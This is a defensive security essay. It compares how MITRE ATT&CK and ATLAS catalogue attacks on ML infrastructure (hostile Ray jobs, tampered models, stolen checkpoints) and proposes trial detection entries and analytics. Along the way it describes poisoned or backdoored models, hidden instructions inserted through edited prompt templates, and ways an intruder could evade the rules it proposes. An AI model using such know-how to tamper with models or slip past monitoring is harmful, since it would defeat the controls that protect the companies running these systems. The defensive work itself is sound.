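A detailed storage log typically records the time, the account, the file, the requesting machine's address and the amount of data sent. When a serving process starts, its account reads the whole checkpoint from an address inside the company. An intruder who has taken over the serving machine can make the same request from the same account and address. The time of the request doesn't help much either, because serving processes also start when machines restart after crashes or when companies add servers to meet demand.

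The log shows a file's path, but not whether the file is an open model or one that cost millions to train. If the company labels its valuable checkpoints, it can limit alerts to those files and examine each unusual read. Labeling old checkpoints also helps, because serving processes rarely load them and a read stands out more.

The caller's identity is the most useful log field when each account has a narrow purpose. The account that serves "order-fraud" should read only that model, so a read by the account that runs the shop's website would be an obvious warning. Many companies are less strict, and Sysdig notes that machines serving image and language models typically run with broad cloud permissions that cover stored models and training data. If one account may read everything, its name in the log is little use as a warning. Even with narrow accounts, the caller's identity doesn't reveal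 an intruder who has taken over the server the account belongs to.

The file's destination separates the two cases better, but the storage log usually shows only which machine received the file. The company needs network records to see where that machine sent it next. Sysdig recommends that inference servers be able to reach only model storage and logging services. That would stop a simple upload to a stranger's server. It may not stop an upload to the intruder's own bucket at the same cloud provider, because the network rule allows traffic to that provider's storage service. The company would also have to restrict which accounts' buckets its machines can use.

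Transfer volume is a poor sign of checkpoint theft at the storage bucket, because every routine load transfers as much data as a theft would. It is a much better sign on the serving machine's outbound connection. A serving process loads a large checkpoint but sends out small answers, so a large outbound transfer is unusual.

This depends on the model's size. For example, a language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would have a checkpoint of 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. Copying it over a link of 1 gigabit per second with no other traffic would take 1,120 seconds, just under 19 minutes.

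Suppose ten servers load this checkpoint every night. The bucket sends out 1,400 GB in routine loads, and the intruder's copy adds a tenth, as much as one extra restart would. But a server that normally sends 200 kilobytes of answers per second would send only about 0.2 GB in those 19 minutes, and the theft increases that amount more than 600-fold.

The intruder could slow the transfer down, which ATT&CK covers under Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030). At 20 megabits per second, the copy takes about fifteen and a half hours, and the server still sends more than thirteen times its normal traffic. The copy would take 81 days if the intruder added no more than a tenth to that normal traffic.

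The retailer's fraud model may be far smaller. A 500 MB model would cross the same link in four seconds and equal about 42 minutes of the server's normal output. An intruder who kept the transfer to a tenth of normal output could finish in seven hours. An alert on outbound volume could catch the copying of the language model but miss the copying of the fraud model, so for small checkpoints the retailer has to check who read the file and where the machine then connected.

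## What do the existing AI-specific catalogues add?

ATT&CK's generic techniques can describe how an intruder reached Ray, MLflow or a serving API, but they don't specifically cover submitting a job, replacing a model version or copying a checkpoint. ATLAS describes altered and stolen models better than ATT&CK does. However, it has no technique for hostile job submission, and it reuses T1190 for break-ins through exposed services.

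### What an ATLAS entry contains

In the data file for the July 2026 release, MITRE gives each ATLAS technique a platform and a maturity grade, and lists a corresponding ATT&CK technique for some.

The platform can be Predictive AI (models that sort or score things, such as "order-fraud"), Generative AI, Agentic AI (language models that act through software tools) or Enterprise, which seems to mean the ordinary computer systems around a model. These categories improve on ATT&CK, which has no platform for machine learning. They distinguish a fraud model from a chatbot but are too coarse to distinguish a job scheduler from a model registry.

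Choosing entries by platform can also hide part of an attack. Manipulate AI Model and AI Artifact Collection apply to all three kinds of AI but not to Enterprise, while Exploit Public-Facing Application, Valid Accounts and Exfiltration via Cyber Means apply only to Enterprise. If the retailer chose only the Predictive AI entries because it runs a predictive model, it would find the entries for altering or collecting that model but miss those for how the intruder got in and took the file out.

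The maturity grades are, in ascending order, Feasible (the technique works in research), Demonstrated and Realized. They help compare the two ways of tampering with a model. Embed Malware, which covers code hidden in a model file, is Realized, while Poison AI Model, which covers changed weights, is only Demonstrated. A company with time for only one control for now might reasonably start with one against hidden code.

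The grades seem to reflect attacks on AI systems that MITRE has recorded, rather than attacks in general. ATLAS grades Command and Scripting Interpreter as only Demonstrated, although ordinary intruders run scripts every day and the ShadowRay attackers ran Python on their victims' clusters. ATLAS's case study of ShadowRay has no separate step for running code, which may explain the low grade. If so, a common technique looks less proven than it is because the analyst who wrote up the attack left out a step.

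About a fifth of ATLAS's techniques and sub-techniques cite a corresponding ATT&CK technique, but an entry without a citation may still have an equivalent in ATT&CK. For example, ATLAS's User Execution has no citation, although its sub-technique Malicious Link cites ATT&CK's User Execution (T1204). At least one citation is wrong. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both cite T1211, which is ATT&CK's ID for Exploitation for Defense Evasion.

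ATLAS techniques have no detection field. Some descriptions include a hint, such as the one for AI Service Web Interface, which suggests monitoring browser automation when malware communicates through a public chatbot. But the entry has no equivalent of ATT&CK's analytics, with their log sources and settings. When an entry cites an ATT&CK technique, an analyst can use the analytics there. This works for Valid Accounts but not for Manipulate AI Model, which has no such citation. The entries that add most to the description of an attack are therefore usually the ones without any detection logic.

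### T1190 as AML.T0049

ATLAS's entry for break-ins through exposed services, AML.T0049, has the same name as T1190 and cites it. The ATLAS description lists the same kinds of target and nothing specific to AI. ATLAS therefore gives analysts no more precise a label for the ShadowRay break-ins than ATT&CK does.

The description also keeps T1190's older definition, which has "a design vulnerability" instead of misconfiguration and refers to "unintended or unanticipated behavior". The older definition fits Ray slightly less well, because a hostile job makes Ray do what its developers intended. An analyst could still argue that it fits because the cluster's owner didn't anticipate jobs from strangers, or because the missing login was a design vulnerability, though Anyscale would dispute the latter.

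MITRE has adapted other borrowed entries more fully:

- Valid Accounts explains that stolen credentials may let an attacker change models in development or production.
- Active Scanning mentions scans for AI development and operations tools, which would include a search for open Ray clusters.
- Masquerading describes an attacker who takes over an abandoned account name on a public model site, so that any system still fetching a model by that name receives the attacker's version.

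The last of these even suggests a control, fetching a fixed version of a model instead of whichever version currently has the name. MITRE could add similar detail about services that accept jobs to AML.T0049 without creating a new technique.

ATLAS's tactics have also diverged from ATT&CK's. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A team that uses both catalogues in one report has to reconcile the tactics by hand.

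### Attacks with no close generic equivalent

ATLAS is most useful for attacks on the model itself. Poison AI Model covers changing the weights directly, training on poisoned data or otherwise interfering with training. The damage may be limited to one category of answers, as when the retailer's model approves orders for a single address. Modify AI Model Architecture covers adding or removing layers, or inserting a second network that changes the model's answers to certain inputs. In ATT&CK, an analyst could file either under Stored Data Manipulation, but would have to explain in the procedure what the attacker had altered.

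In July 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for another kind of tampering, Modify Prompt Construction Logic. A template combines the user's question with instructions and markers to form a language model's input. Some file formats, such as GGUF, can store this template in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the template can insert hidden instructions into every later conversation without adding malware or changing the weights. A company that checks only the weights for changes would miss the edit, but a hash of the whole file would reveal it.

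Corrupt AI Model is even narrower. An attacker damages a model file so that a security scanner can't open it properly, but the harmful code at the start of the file runs before loading fails. ATLAS grades this technique as Realized, and its Vulnerability Scanning mitigation addresses it by recommending scanners that can examine files they can't fully load. The retailer can learn from this entry that a file its scanner failed to read needs more attention than one it read successfully. A generic entry for malicious files would also be accurate, but it wouldn't include that practical detail.

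Other entries concern what an outsider can learn from a model's answers. Infer Training Data Membership, for example, describes determining whether a particular person's record was in the training data. No file leaves the company and no process starts, so the generic techniques for collecting and exfiltrating data barely cover it.

MITRE sometimes divides one attack among several entries. Suppose an intruder hides code in a pickle file and the retailer's serving process loads it. Embed Malware covers making the file, Unsafe AI Artifacts covers loading it, and AI Artifacts, a sub-technique of Machine Compromise, covers taking over the machine. MITRE rates the first two Realized and the third only Feasible. An analyst can justify the difference, because running code is a smaller achievement than taking over a system. But a defender who looks up only the third entry would get the impression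 that attackers haven't yet used harmful model files.

### Job submission, artifact tampering and checkpoint access

A catalogue entry can name the object of an attack, such as a model, or the workflow operation the attacker uses, such as submitting a job or registering a new version. Naming the operation helps with detection because defenders can usually tell from it which log to check.

| Behaviour | Nearest ATLAS entry | What the entry names |
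|---|---|---|
| Job submission | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) for access; Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) for the code | Neither |
| Artifact tampering, in a model registry or storage bucket | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | The object |
| Artifact tampering, in a container registry | Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) | Both |
| Checkpoint access | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | The object |

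Job submission has the weakest coverage. No ATLAS technique mentions sending a job to a scheduler, and the two nearest entries are copies of ATT&CK techniques that an analyst would have used anyway.

ATLAS comes closer to describing the browser attack on Ray, CVE-2025-62593. Its Malicious Link entry gives the example of an AI agent that doesn't check which website a connection comes from, so any site can reach it and use it to enter an otherwise closed network. The attack on Ray is nearly the same. However, the entry relies on someone clicking a link, and a malicious advertisement needs no click. The entry also doesn't cover the job that follows the connection.

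The retailer can learn from Manipulate AI Model that someone may alter the "order-fraud" model, but not that the intruder would have to register version 8 or overwrite the file behind version 7. The entry for container registries includes the equivalent step, so a defender who reads it knows to look for an existing tag that suddenly points to a new image. MITRE could describe the replacement of a model version in the same way.

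AI Artifact Collection has the shortest description of the three. In this technique, attackers collect models, datasets and records of how a model behaves, either to steal them or to prepare another attack. The description doesn't specify where attackers find these artifacts, and no ATLAS technique uses the word "checkpoint". The word appears in a mitigation, Limit Model Artifact Release, but that covers what a company publishes, not who can read its private storage.

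In July 2026, MITRE revised the ATLAS entry Unsafe AI Artifacts to explain that a harmful model file need not exploit a software vulnerability, because it may use functions that the serving software supports on purpose. The same explanation would apply to a hostile Ray job. So ATLAS's lack of an entry for job submission can't be explained by a rule that techniques must involve a bug.

### Registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines

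ATLAS's Lateral Movement tactic, which MITRE added in October 2025, comes closest to describing the retailer's whole workflow. Its description lists model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as systems attackers may move towards, and these categories cover both MLflow and Ray.

The techniques don't follow this up. None of them, under Lateral Movement or any other tactic, mentions an experiment tracker. Several mention model registries, but mainly as places where attackers publish or store harmful models. The AI Artifacts entry, for instance, notes that one harmful file in a registry may affect many systems. Training Data Poisoning mentions an attacker who has gained access to a training pipeline, but it covers the data, not the jobs the pipeline runs.

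Use Alternate Authentication Material is the technique that most directly covers moving between services. It includes stolen access tokens and browser cookies, and one sub-technique includes cookies that may give access to AI development and operations tools. The technique would describe an intruder using an engineer's stolen cookie to open a company's registry, but not what the intruder does next. It doesn't apply if the registry has no login.

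Even ATLAS's entry for shared repositories, Data from Information Repositories, adds little. Its examples include SharePoint, Confluence and SQL databases, but no model registry.

### Controls for registries and model endpoints

The mitigations are more specific to the workflow than the techniques are. Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest recommends that companies restrict access to their internal model registries, a control missing from an MLflow server without a login. A companion mitigation for models in production is to require authentication on API endpoints. This fills a gap for serving APIs, because T1190's mitigations omit logins. Neither mitigation mentions the interface through which a cluster accepts jobs.

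ATLAS also assigns each mitigation to phases of the machine-learning lifecycle, from planning and data preparation to deployment and monitoring. This can help a company decide which team should apply a control, but the assignments need checking. ATLAS assigns Verify AI Artifacts, the control for checking file hashes, to the phases up to model engineering but not to deployment, where the serving process would have to do the check. It does assign Code Signing to deployment, so a retailer that read both entries would probably find the right control.

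### The Secure AI project

Much of ATLAS's recent growth comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the phase that ended with the April updates. Sixteen companies took part, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several large banks. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also introduced a filter for maturity grades and moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so individual entries may have changed since July.

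The project concentrated on language models and AI agents. Entries that ATLAS dates to January through April 2026 include Deploy AI Agent, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, and three ways of running up a victim's bill for AI queries. These are sensible priorities for companies that use chatbots and agents, but they do little to help a company whose main exposure is a Ray cluster.

Cunningham and Dotter also describe work on emulation, in which a defender safely imitates an attack to check whether monitoring detects it. Emulation could eventually supply the evidence on detection that ATLAS lacks, by showing whether a rule written for a particular technique works. The first scenarios imitate prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a chatbot reads. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automated attack exercises. A similar scenario for job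 submission would need a test cluster and a harmless job, which a company that already runs Ray could set up without much trouble.

### AI techniques in ATT&CK version 20

ATT&CK itself gained AI-related techniques in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. In its summary of that version, MITRE announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for business networks but doesn't name them. The wording could refer to attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI against ordinary targets, or both.

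The release also adds a campaign entry for a breach of Mexican government infrastructure in which the attackers used AI, but this entry doesn't show what the new techniques cover. Without the techniques' names and definitions, it is unclear whether any of them describes an attack on a training cluster, a model registry or a serving API. The earlier comparisons between ATLAS and ATT&CK's generic techniques still hold, but some ATLAS entries without a close generic equivalent may now have a counterpart among the new techniques.

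### Sorting attacks by phase or by platform feature

*Towards Secure MLOps* organises these attacks by workflow phase instead of by the attacker's goals. Its scheme combines ATLAS and ATT&CK with academic papers, company reports, technical blogs and a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications from the security group OWASP. The paper also describes the knowledge and abilities that different attackers might have, and groups the available defences to match the attacks.

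Their main criticism of earlier surveys is that most examine only one family of attacks, such as poisoning, or one phase. The criticism is fair for the retailer's workflow, where a hostile job during training can produce the altered model that causes harm after deployment. Sorting by phase also links each technique to a stage of the workflow, which ATLAS does only for mitigations. If a technique belongs to training, the defender has at least a rough idea of which team and systems to get records from.

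A phase is still a broad category. Training may involve Ray's job records, MLflow's run history and the storage log, and the phase label doesn't indicate which of them shows the attack. ATLAS also has no entry for job submission, and the survey can't easily supply one because it depends on ATLAS for its list of techniques.

The survey checks its scheme against real incidents and exercises by security testers, many of them from ATLAS's own case studies. These cases can show that an attack is possible or has happened, but not that sorting attacks by phase helps anyone detect them. Neither the survey's research questions nor its list of contributions includes a test of detection rules. The incident evidence also needs care. Oligo's estimate does not support the survey's claim that the ShadowRay attackers exfiltrated more than $1 billion worth of data.

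JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing programs, proposed another arrangement in *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), which sorts attacks by platform feature. This is closer to how defenders work, because a feature such as a model registry often has its own settings, permissions and log. An engineer responsible for MLflow could start from the registry without first working out the attacker's tactic. But products combine features differently, so an engineer protecting a single Ollama interface, for example, would have to look under both queries and model management. Sorting by feature can direct defenders to the right log, but only a test with both hostile and legitimate requests would show whether they can tell the two apart in that log.

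## Would workflow-specific entries lead to better detection and controls?

A catalogue entry improves security only if it leads someone to write a better rule, collect a missing log or add a control. The easiest way to judge whether a workflow-specific entry could do that is to draft one and compare it with what the generic techniques already give defenders.

### Three trial entries

The three entries below are illustrations drafted for this comparison. They aren't part of ATT&CK or ATLAS, and nobody has tested their analytics. Their time limits are placeholders that defenders would replace after checking their own records.

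| Unauthorized job submission | Trial entry | Generic techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An attacker gets a compute cluster's scheduler to run their code by submitting it as a job | T1190 for reaching an exposed service, Software Deployment Tools (T1072) for the job, Python (T1059.006) for the code |
| Exclusion | Code that runs through a software bug without passing through the scheduler; tasks set on an operating system's own timer | None that concerns jobs |
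| Log fields | Submitter, and how the cluster verified them; source address; time; command, settings and a hash of the code | For T1190: web requests and errors, new processes, outbound connections |
| Mitigations | A separate login for each person and pipeline; a network rule that admits jobs only from known machines; few permissions for the account that jobs run under | For T1190: network limits, updates and narrow permissions, among others, but no login |

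The analytic for this entry counts unfamiliar features of a job:

```
for each job the scheduler accepts:
    score = 0
    if no login verified the submitter, or they sent no job in the last 30 days:
        add 1 to score
    if the source address sent no job in the last 30 days:
        add 1 to score
    if the code and settings match no approved release and no earlier job:
        add 1 to score
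    if score is 2 or more: alert
```

This entry adds the most of the three. It recommends that defenders check the scheduler's own records, which none of the generic techniques mention, and that they require a login.

| Artifact tampering | Trial entry | Generic techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An attacker changes or replaces a stored model, dataset, configuration or evaluation result, so that later users load the attacker's version | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) for changed weights; Implant Internal Image (T1525), by analogy, for hidden code |
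| Exclusion | Artifacts that someone altered before the company obtained them, which Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) covers | None that concerns models |
| Log fields | Version and path; hash at approval and at loading; uploading account; training run; approver | Mainly changes to files and images, which look much the same for an honest new version |
| Mitigations | A signature that the serving process checks; approval by a second person; write access for the training pipeline only | Code signing for T1525; encryption, remote storage and file permissions for T1565.001 |

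For a model, the analytic runs when the serving process loads a version, because that is when tampering starts to do harm:

```
before a serving process loads a model version:
    if the file's hash differs from the hash recorded at approval: block and alert
    if no recorded training run produced the file: alert
    if an account other than the training pipeline's uploaded it: alert
```

The rule never examines the weights, so it works equally well against hidden code and against a model that approves orders to one address. Like a signature, it would miss a model that a hostile job had altered during training. This is one reason to keep the entries separate but read them together.

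| Unauthorized checkpoint access | Trial entry | Generic techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An attacker reads or copies a private checkpoint, wherever the company stores it | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) or one of three similar techniques, plus one for sending the file out |
| Exclusion | Downloads of a published model; reconstruction of a model from its answers | None that concerns models |
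| Log fields | Account; file and its sensitivity label; requesting machine; start times of serving processes; outbound traffic | File or storage access records, network traffic |
| Mitigations | One account per model, able to read only that model; limits on where serving machines can send data; offline storage for old checkpoints | Narrow permissions, a second login factor, encryption |

```
when an account reads a file labelled as a private checkpoint:
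    if the account is not on the file's list of expected readers: alert
    if no serving process started on that machine within 10 minutes of the read: alert
```

This entry adds the least because the generic techniques already lead to the storage log and most of the right controls. It adds the list of expected readers and the comparison with process starts, but an intruder who controls the serving machine could defeat the comparison by restarting the serving process.

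### When honest and hostile use look the same

All three behaviours also occur in legitimate work. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls a technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent. Its example is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), looking up a machine's network settings, which administrators do routinely. MITRE also lists this technique for the ShadowRay campaign.

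The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* uses a flowchart to sort attacks by whether the attacker brought the tool or found it already there, whether the tool was used in a standard way, and whether the access looks legitimate. These distinctions do little to help a defender identify a hostile Ray job, because Ray was already there and runs the job as its makers intended. If the intruder has stolen a token, the access looks legitimate too. The defender can then check only whether the job was abnormal for the person who seems to have sent it.

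Feffer and colleagues answer such questions with three kinds of context. Peripheral context comes from outside the company, such as a report that attackers are scanning for Ray clusters. Technique-level context is the who, what, when and where of the event itself. Chain-level context is whatever else happened around the same time.

Suppose two jobs reach the retailer's cluster on the same night. Both install a package, download a file from GitHub and use every graphics processor. One comes from the build server under the pipeline's account, and the other comes from a machine that has never submitted a job, under an engineer's account. The "what" is identical, and the "when" is weak evidence because people often run long training jobs overnight. The "who" and "where" distinguish the two jobs, if the cluster records them.

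Looking at the sequence of techniques would help if the second job then read the machine's password hashes. The Center's analysts searched past breaches for such pairs of techniques and found, for example, that attackers often sent data out right after archiving it. Most of the resulting analytics link only two techniques, because a longer chain misses attacks that skip a step.

Defenders can combine such signs in two ways. In direct correlation, every event must occur, each depending on the one before. In loose correlation, the defender counts signs that point to the same user or system and alerts when the count passes a threshold. The trial analytic for jobs uses loose correlation, since any two of its three signs are enough. A team that waits for the whole chain in DET0080 is using direct correlation. Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of strict sequences often outweigh their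 benefits, which is a reason to write a different kind of rule for Ray, whichever technique the rule belongs to.

Context doesn't always show whether a job is legitimate. When a new employee submits a first job from a new laptop, the submitter, address and code are all unfamiliar, as they would be with an intruder's job, so somebody has to check with the employee.

### A false-alarm calculation for job submission

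A rule that catches most hostile jobs can still be useless if legitimate jobs also trigger it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* gives the two standard measures, precision (the share of an analytic's matches that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious events that it detects).

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a research cluster receives 1,000 legitimate jobs a day, and an attacker submits two more during an intrusion. A process rule alerts when a job starts a shell or a download tool. It catches 90% of hostile jobs but also flags 20% of legitimate ones, which usually start these tools to install packages. The context rule, which is the trial analytic above, uses submitter, source and job history. It catches 80% of hostile jobs and flags 1% of legitimate ones.

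| Per day | Process rule | Context rule |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 |
| False alerts | 1,000 × 0.20 = 200 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| All alerts | 201.8 | 11.6 |
| Precision | 1.8 ÷ 201.8 = 0.9% | 1.6 ÷ 11.6 = 13.8% |

At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need almost 34 hours to review one day's alerts from the process rule and just under two hours for the context rule. The context rule misses twice as many hostile jobs, 0.4 a day compared with 0.2. But a small team can't read 200 alerts a day, so it would probably switch the process rule off and catch nothing with it. On a day with no intruder, the process rule would still produce 200 alerts and the context rule 10.

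The context rule's false-alarm rate could be higher on a cluster with no login. Every job would score a point for an unverified submitter, so any job with new code or a new source address would trigger an alert. If this raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the rule would produce 100 false alerts a day and its precision would fall to 1.6 ÷ 101.6, or 1.6%. The missing login might also help the rule catch more hostile jobs, but even if it caught both of them every day, precision would be only 2%. At a false-alarm rate of about 18%, the context rule would lose its original precision advantage.

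The calculation can't show that a real context rule has a 1% false-alarm rate. A defender can measure the rate by running the rule silently for a few weeks and counting the false alarms. The rate may be below 1% on a cluster that runs the same pipelines every night, and much higher on one where researchers try new code from new machines.

As with the MLflow rules, the label doesn't affect any of these figures, so a new entry helps only if it makes someone more likely to write the rule.

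### Rules that an attacker can't easily avoid

An attacker who knows about the context rule will try to look familiar. The Center studies this problem in a project called Summiting the Pyramid, which scores how much effort it takes to evade a rule. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend three steps:

1. Find a spanning set, meaning a set of observable events that occur however the attacker carries out the technique.
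2. Among the spanning sets, choose the one most specific to malicious behaviour, putting resistance to evasion ahead of accuracy.
3. Exclude known legitimate activity, using only values that the attacker would find hard to change. Otherwise the attacker can hide inside the exclusion.

For job submission, the scheduler's record of accepting a job is a good candidate for the spanning set. It should appear whether the job arrives from the internet, from a stolen laptop or through a developer's browser, and regardless of the code's language. A rule that alerts on a shell misses an attacker who stays inside Python, but the scheduler must accept every job it runs. On its own, though, this event is too imprecise to alert on. In the example, alerting on every job would catch both hostile jobs but produce 1,002 alerts, a precision of 0.2%.

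The trial analytic therefore depends entirely on its exclusions, and they have a weakness. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Observables Quick Search* ranks observable values from 1, the easiest for an attacker to change, to 5. User names and source addresses rank 1, and the result of a login and the service that checked it rank 3. When an analytic requires two observables together, the Center gives the analytic the lower of their scores.

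An exclusion for familiar user names would be particularly weak on a service like MLflow, where the training program supplies the name by default. An exclusion for names that a login has verified is stronger. On a private network, the source address may deserve more trust than its rank suggests, since an attacker would usually need control of a familiar machine to send a job from its address. The browser attack on Ray gave attackers that control.

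File hashes also rank at 1, because an attacker can change one byte of a malicious program and get a new hash. In the trial analytics, the defender instead uses the hash to recognise approved code or an approved model. An attacker would have to produce a harmful file with the same hash as a harmless one, which is practically impossible with a modern hash function. For jobs, the hash has to cover the settings as well as the code, or an attacker could run an approved program with harmful settings. The hash is a strong exclusion for a production pipeline, but it is of little use to researchers who change their code every hour.

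### Evidence on coverage and detection

Two studies give reasons to doubt that ATT&CK labels reliably show which attacks a company can detect. Adding a label for job submission therefore may not show the company a gap in its detection.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, compared the labels on 2,251 detection rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK as of October 2022. Each product had rules for 48% to 55% of the techniques. Splunk and Elastic also score their rules by risk, and when the researchers kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell from 52% to 25% for Splunk and from 48% to 26% for Elastic. About half the techniques these two products covered therefore had only lower-risk rules, which an analyst would probably look at last.

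The researchers then found 37 specific threats, such as a particular vulnerability or piece of malware, that appeared in the rules of more than one product. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label. Only one threat had identical labels. In one case, the same Windows command, which attackers use to borrow another user's permissions, would trigger a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic labeled it Access Token Manipulation, and Splunk gave it two other technique labels, though all three labels are defensible.

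Some disagreement is expected, since a criminal group does many things and each vendor may detect a different one. A MITRE staff member told the researchers that the variety might even be good. But it makes a label poor evidence of what a rule catches. Adding entries may also increase the disagreement, because more labels with overlapping meanings give vendors more to choose from. The exclusions in the trial entries are meant to limit this.

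A further 53 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers inferred the reasons from MITRE's descriptions and didn't ask the vendors. They attributed 21 of these gaps to ineffective detection methods, nine to vague ones and nine to techniques that depend on the customer's own applications. Some techniques had more than one reason. This may be the most relevant result for a workflow-specific entry. Hostile job submission is ambiguous and depends heavily on the customer's own setup, so vendors could easily write no rule for an entry that only defines it. An entry with exact log fields and a usable analytic would be more likely to get one.

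Virkud and colleagues left out sub-techniques because the vendors rarely used them to label rules. If that continues, many vendors might not label any rules with a narrow entry placed under a broad technique.

They compared rules and labels but ran no attacks. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used results from simulated attacks. MITRE imitates known intrusion groups on test networks and publishes which steps each vendor's product recorded and which it recognised as malicious. The study covered four rounds of these tests from 2018 to 2022, with 37 vendors in all and 109 to 174 steps per round.

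Their example of a misleading score comes from the third round. CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection across 20 steps, which contained 174 smaller ones. Its product recorded nothing for 22 of the smaller steps, and it recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them. It therefore raised an alarm for 64 of the 174, or 37%. Both percentages can be accurate because they measure different things. A Ray job that sits unread in a log would also count as recorded.

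Neither study directly tests whether a product that labels more techniques detects more attacks, and neither includes a training cluster or a model registry. Together, they show that a coverage figure depends heavily on the size of the units being counted and on what qualifies a unit as covered.

That could be an argument for smaller units, and the Center has developed one that doesn't require new ATT&CK entries. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls it an implementation, a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, someone can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, the command line or the registry, and each route leaves different evidence. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its implementation coverage is 2/8. A heatmap, the usual coloured chart of techniques, might show the company as fully covered.

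A company could apply this to T1190 by treating a valid job sent to an exposed scheduler as one implementation and an injection attack on a web form as another. The Center's published tools don't yet make this easy. Its catalogue of implementations draws on ATT&CK's technique and procedure descriptions and on Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. The Jobs API doesn't appear on MITRE's campaign page for ShadowRay, so a catalogue built from that page would probably omit it. The detailed mappings from behaviour to log fields cover Sysmon and Windows Security events, neither of which records a Ray job.

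Researchers could test the value of a workflow-specific entry with a fairly small experiment. They could ask two groups of detection engineers to protect the same Ray cluster, giving both groups the generic entries but only one the trial entry. They would then replay a month of legitimate jobs mixed with some harmless imitations of hostile ones, and compare the two groups' precision, recall and choice of logs. If the group with only the generic entries asked for the scheduler's records unprompted, the new entry would have added little.

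### Is the real problem missing logs and logins?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the label doesn't matter. Requiring a login on the ShadowRay victims' clusters would have kept strangers out, whatever analysts later called the attack. If a company doesn't record who submits jobs, adding a catalogue entry won't produce those records.

The analytics in the trial entries depend on data that may not be available. The job analytic loses most of its precision without a login. The tampering analytic has no hash to compare against if nobody recorded one at approval. The checkpoint analytic needs detailed storage logs, which a customer usually has to turn on.

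The problem is common outside machine learning too. A practitioner writing for SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst searching web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain, so the search ran normally but could never have found anything. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports that the vendor CardinalOps found that, on average, 13% of the detection rules in companies' log-analysis systems can never trigger, because of problems such as misconfigured sources and missing fields. CardinalOps has a commercial interest in the problem, but this kind of failure is plausible, and it could affect rules whose ATT&CK labels are correct.

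Logs and logins come first, as the sceptic says, but they aren't enough. An intruder with a stolen token can still submit jobs to a cluster that requires a login. To catch this, the company needs a rule that compares each job with normal use, and someone has to know to look in the scheduler's records.

An entry can help security teams decide what data to collect, because they already use ATT&CK for this. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) looked for the smallest set of logs that can support good detection of an ambiguous technique. They listed the kinds of data named on the technique's ATT&CK page, found specific logs for each kind, and checked which of those logs public detection rules already used. They kept a log only if it could help separate malicious from benign activity and was detailed, timely and robust enough to justify the cost of collecting it.

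A team that followed the same process for a Ray cluster would look at web requests, processes and network traffic if it started from T1190, but at the job record and the login if it started from the trial entry. In the second case, it might discover that Ray had no login to record, which is useful to know before an attack.

ATT&CK's existing data components wouldn't lead to better detection and controls by themselves. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Data Components*, a list of changes between versions 18 and 19, gives MITRE's definition of the component for job creation. That definition covers tasks that run at a set time or in response to a trigger, which leaves out most Ray jobs. But MITRE already lists log sources for single products, such as the login service Okta, and could list a scheduler's job log in the same way.

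Government bodies and vendors also pass ATT&CK's priorities on to others. WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, is a checklist of the ATT&CK data sources that organisations should collect first. It also says that their service providers should report detection coverage every month. Splunk's *A Data-Driven Approach to Windows Advanced Audit Policy* combines ATT&CK mappings with data on real incidents to recommend which Windows logs a company should turn on. If ATT&CK named the records of a job scheduler, companies that have never read about ShadowRay could learn from documents like these to collect them.

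The effect of workflow-specific entries would depend on how people use the catalogue. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* ranks kinds of data by how many ATT&CK techniques they help detect. Process creation comes first with 452, and application logs, which would include a Ray job record, come eighth with 98. Three new entries would raise that figure to 101 at most, and application logs would still be eighth. A team that buys storage by this ranking wouldn't change its plans, but a team that starts from its own systems and looks up "job submission" might.

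The link to controls is more direct. An entry for job submission could have its own list of requirements in the Center's mappings to security standards, instead of sharing T1190's. An auditor could then ask the retailer to show that its scheduler rejects jobs submitted without a valid login, which is a yes-or-no check.

Vendors may be harder to influence. Anyscale left Ray's new login off by default even after two years of vulnerability reports and attacks, which put more pressure on the company than a catalogue entry would have. But customers might have learned sooner from an entry that an exposed dashboard could run code.

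## What would finer entries cost to maintain, and where could the detail be kept?

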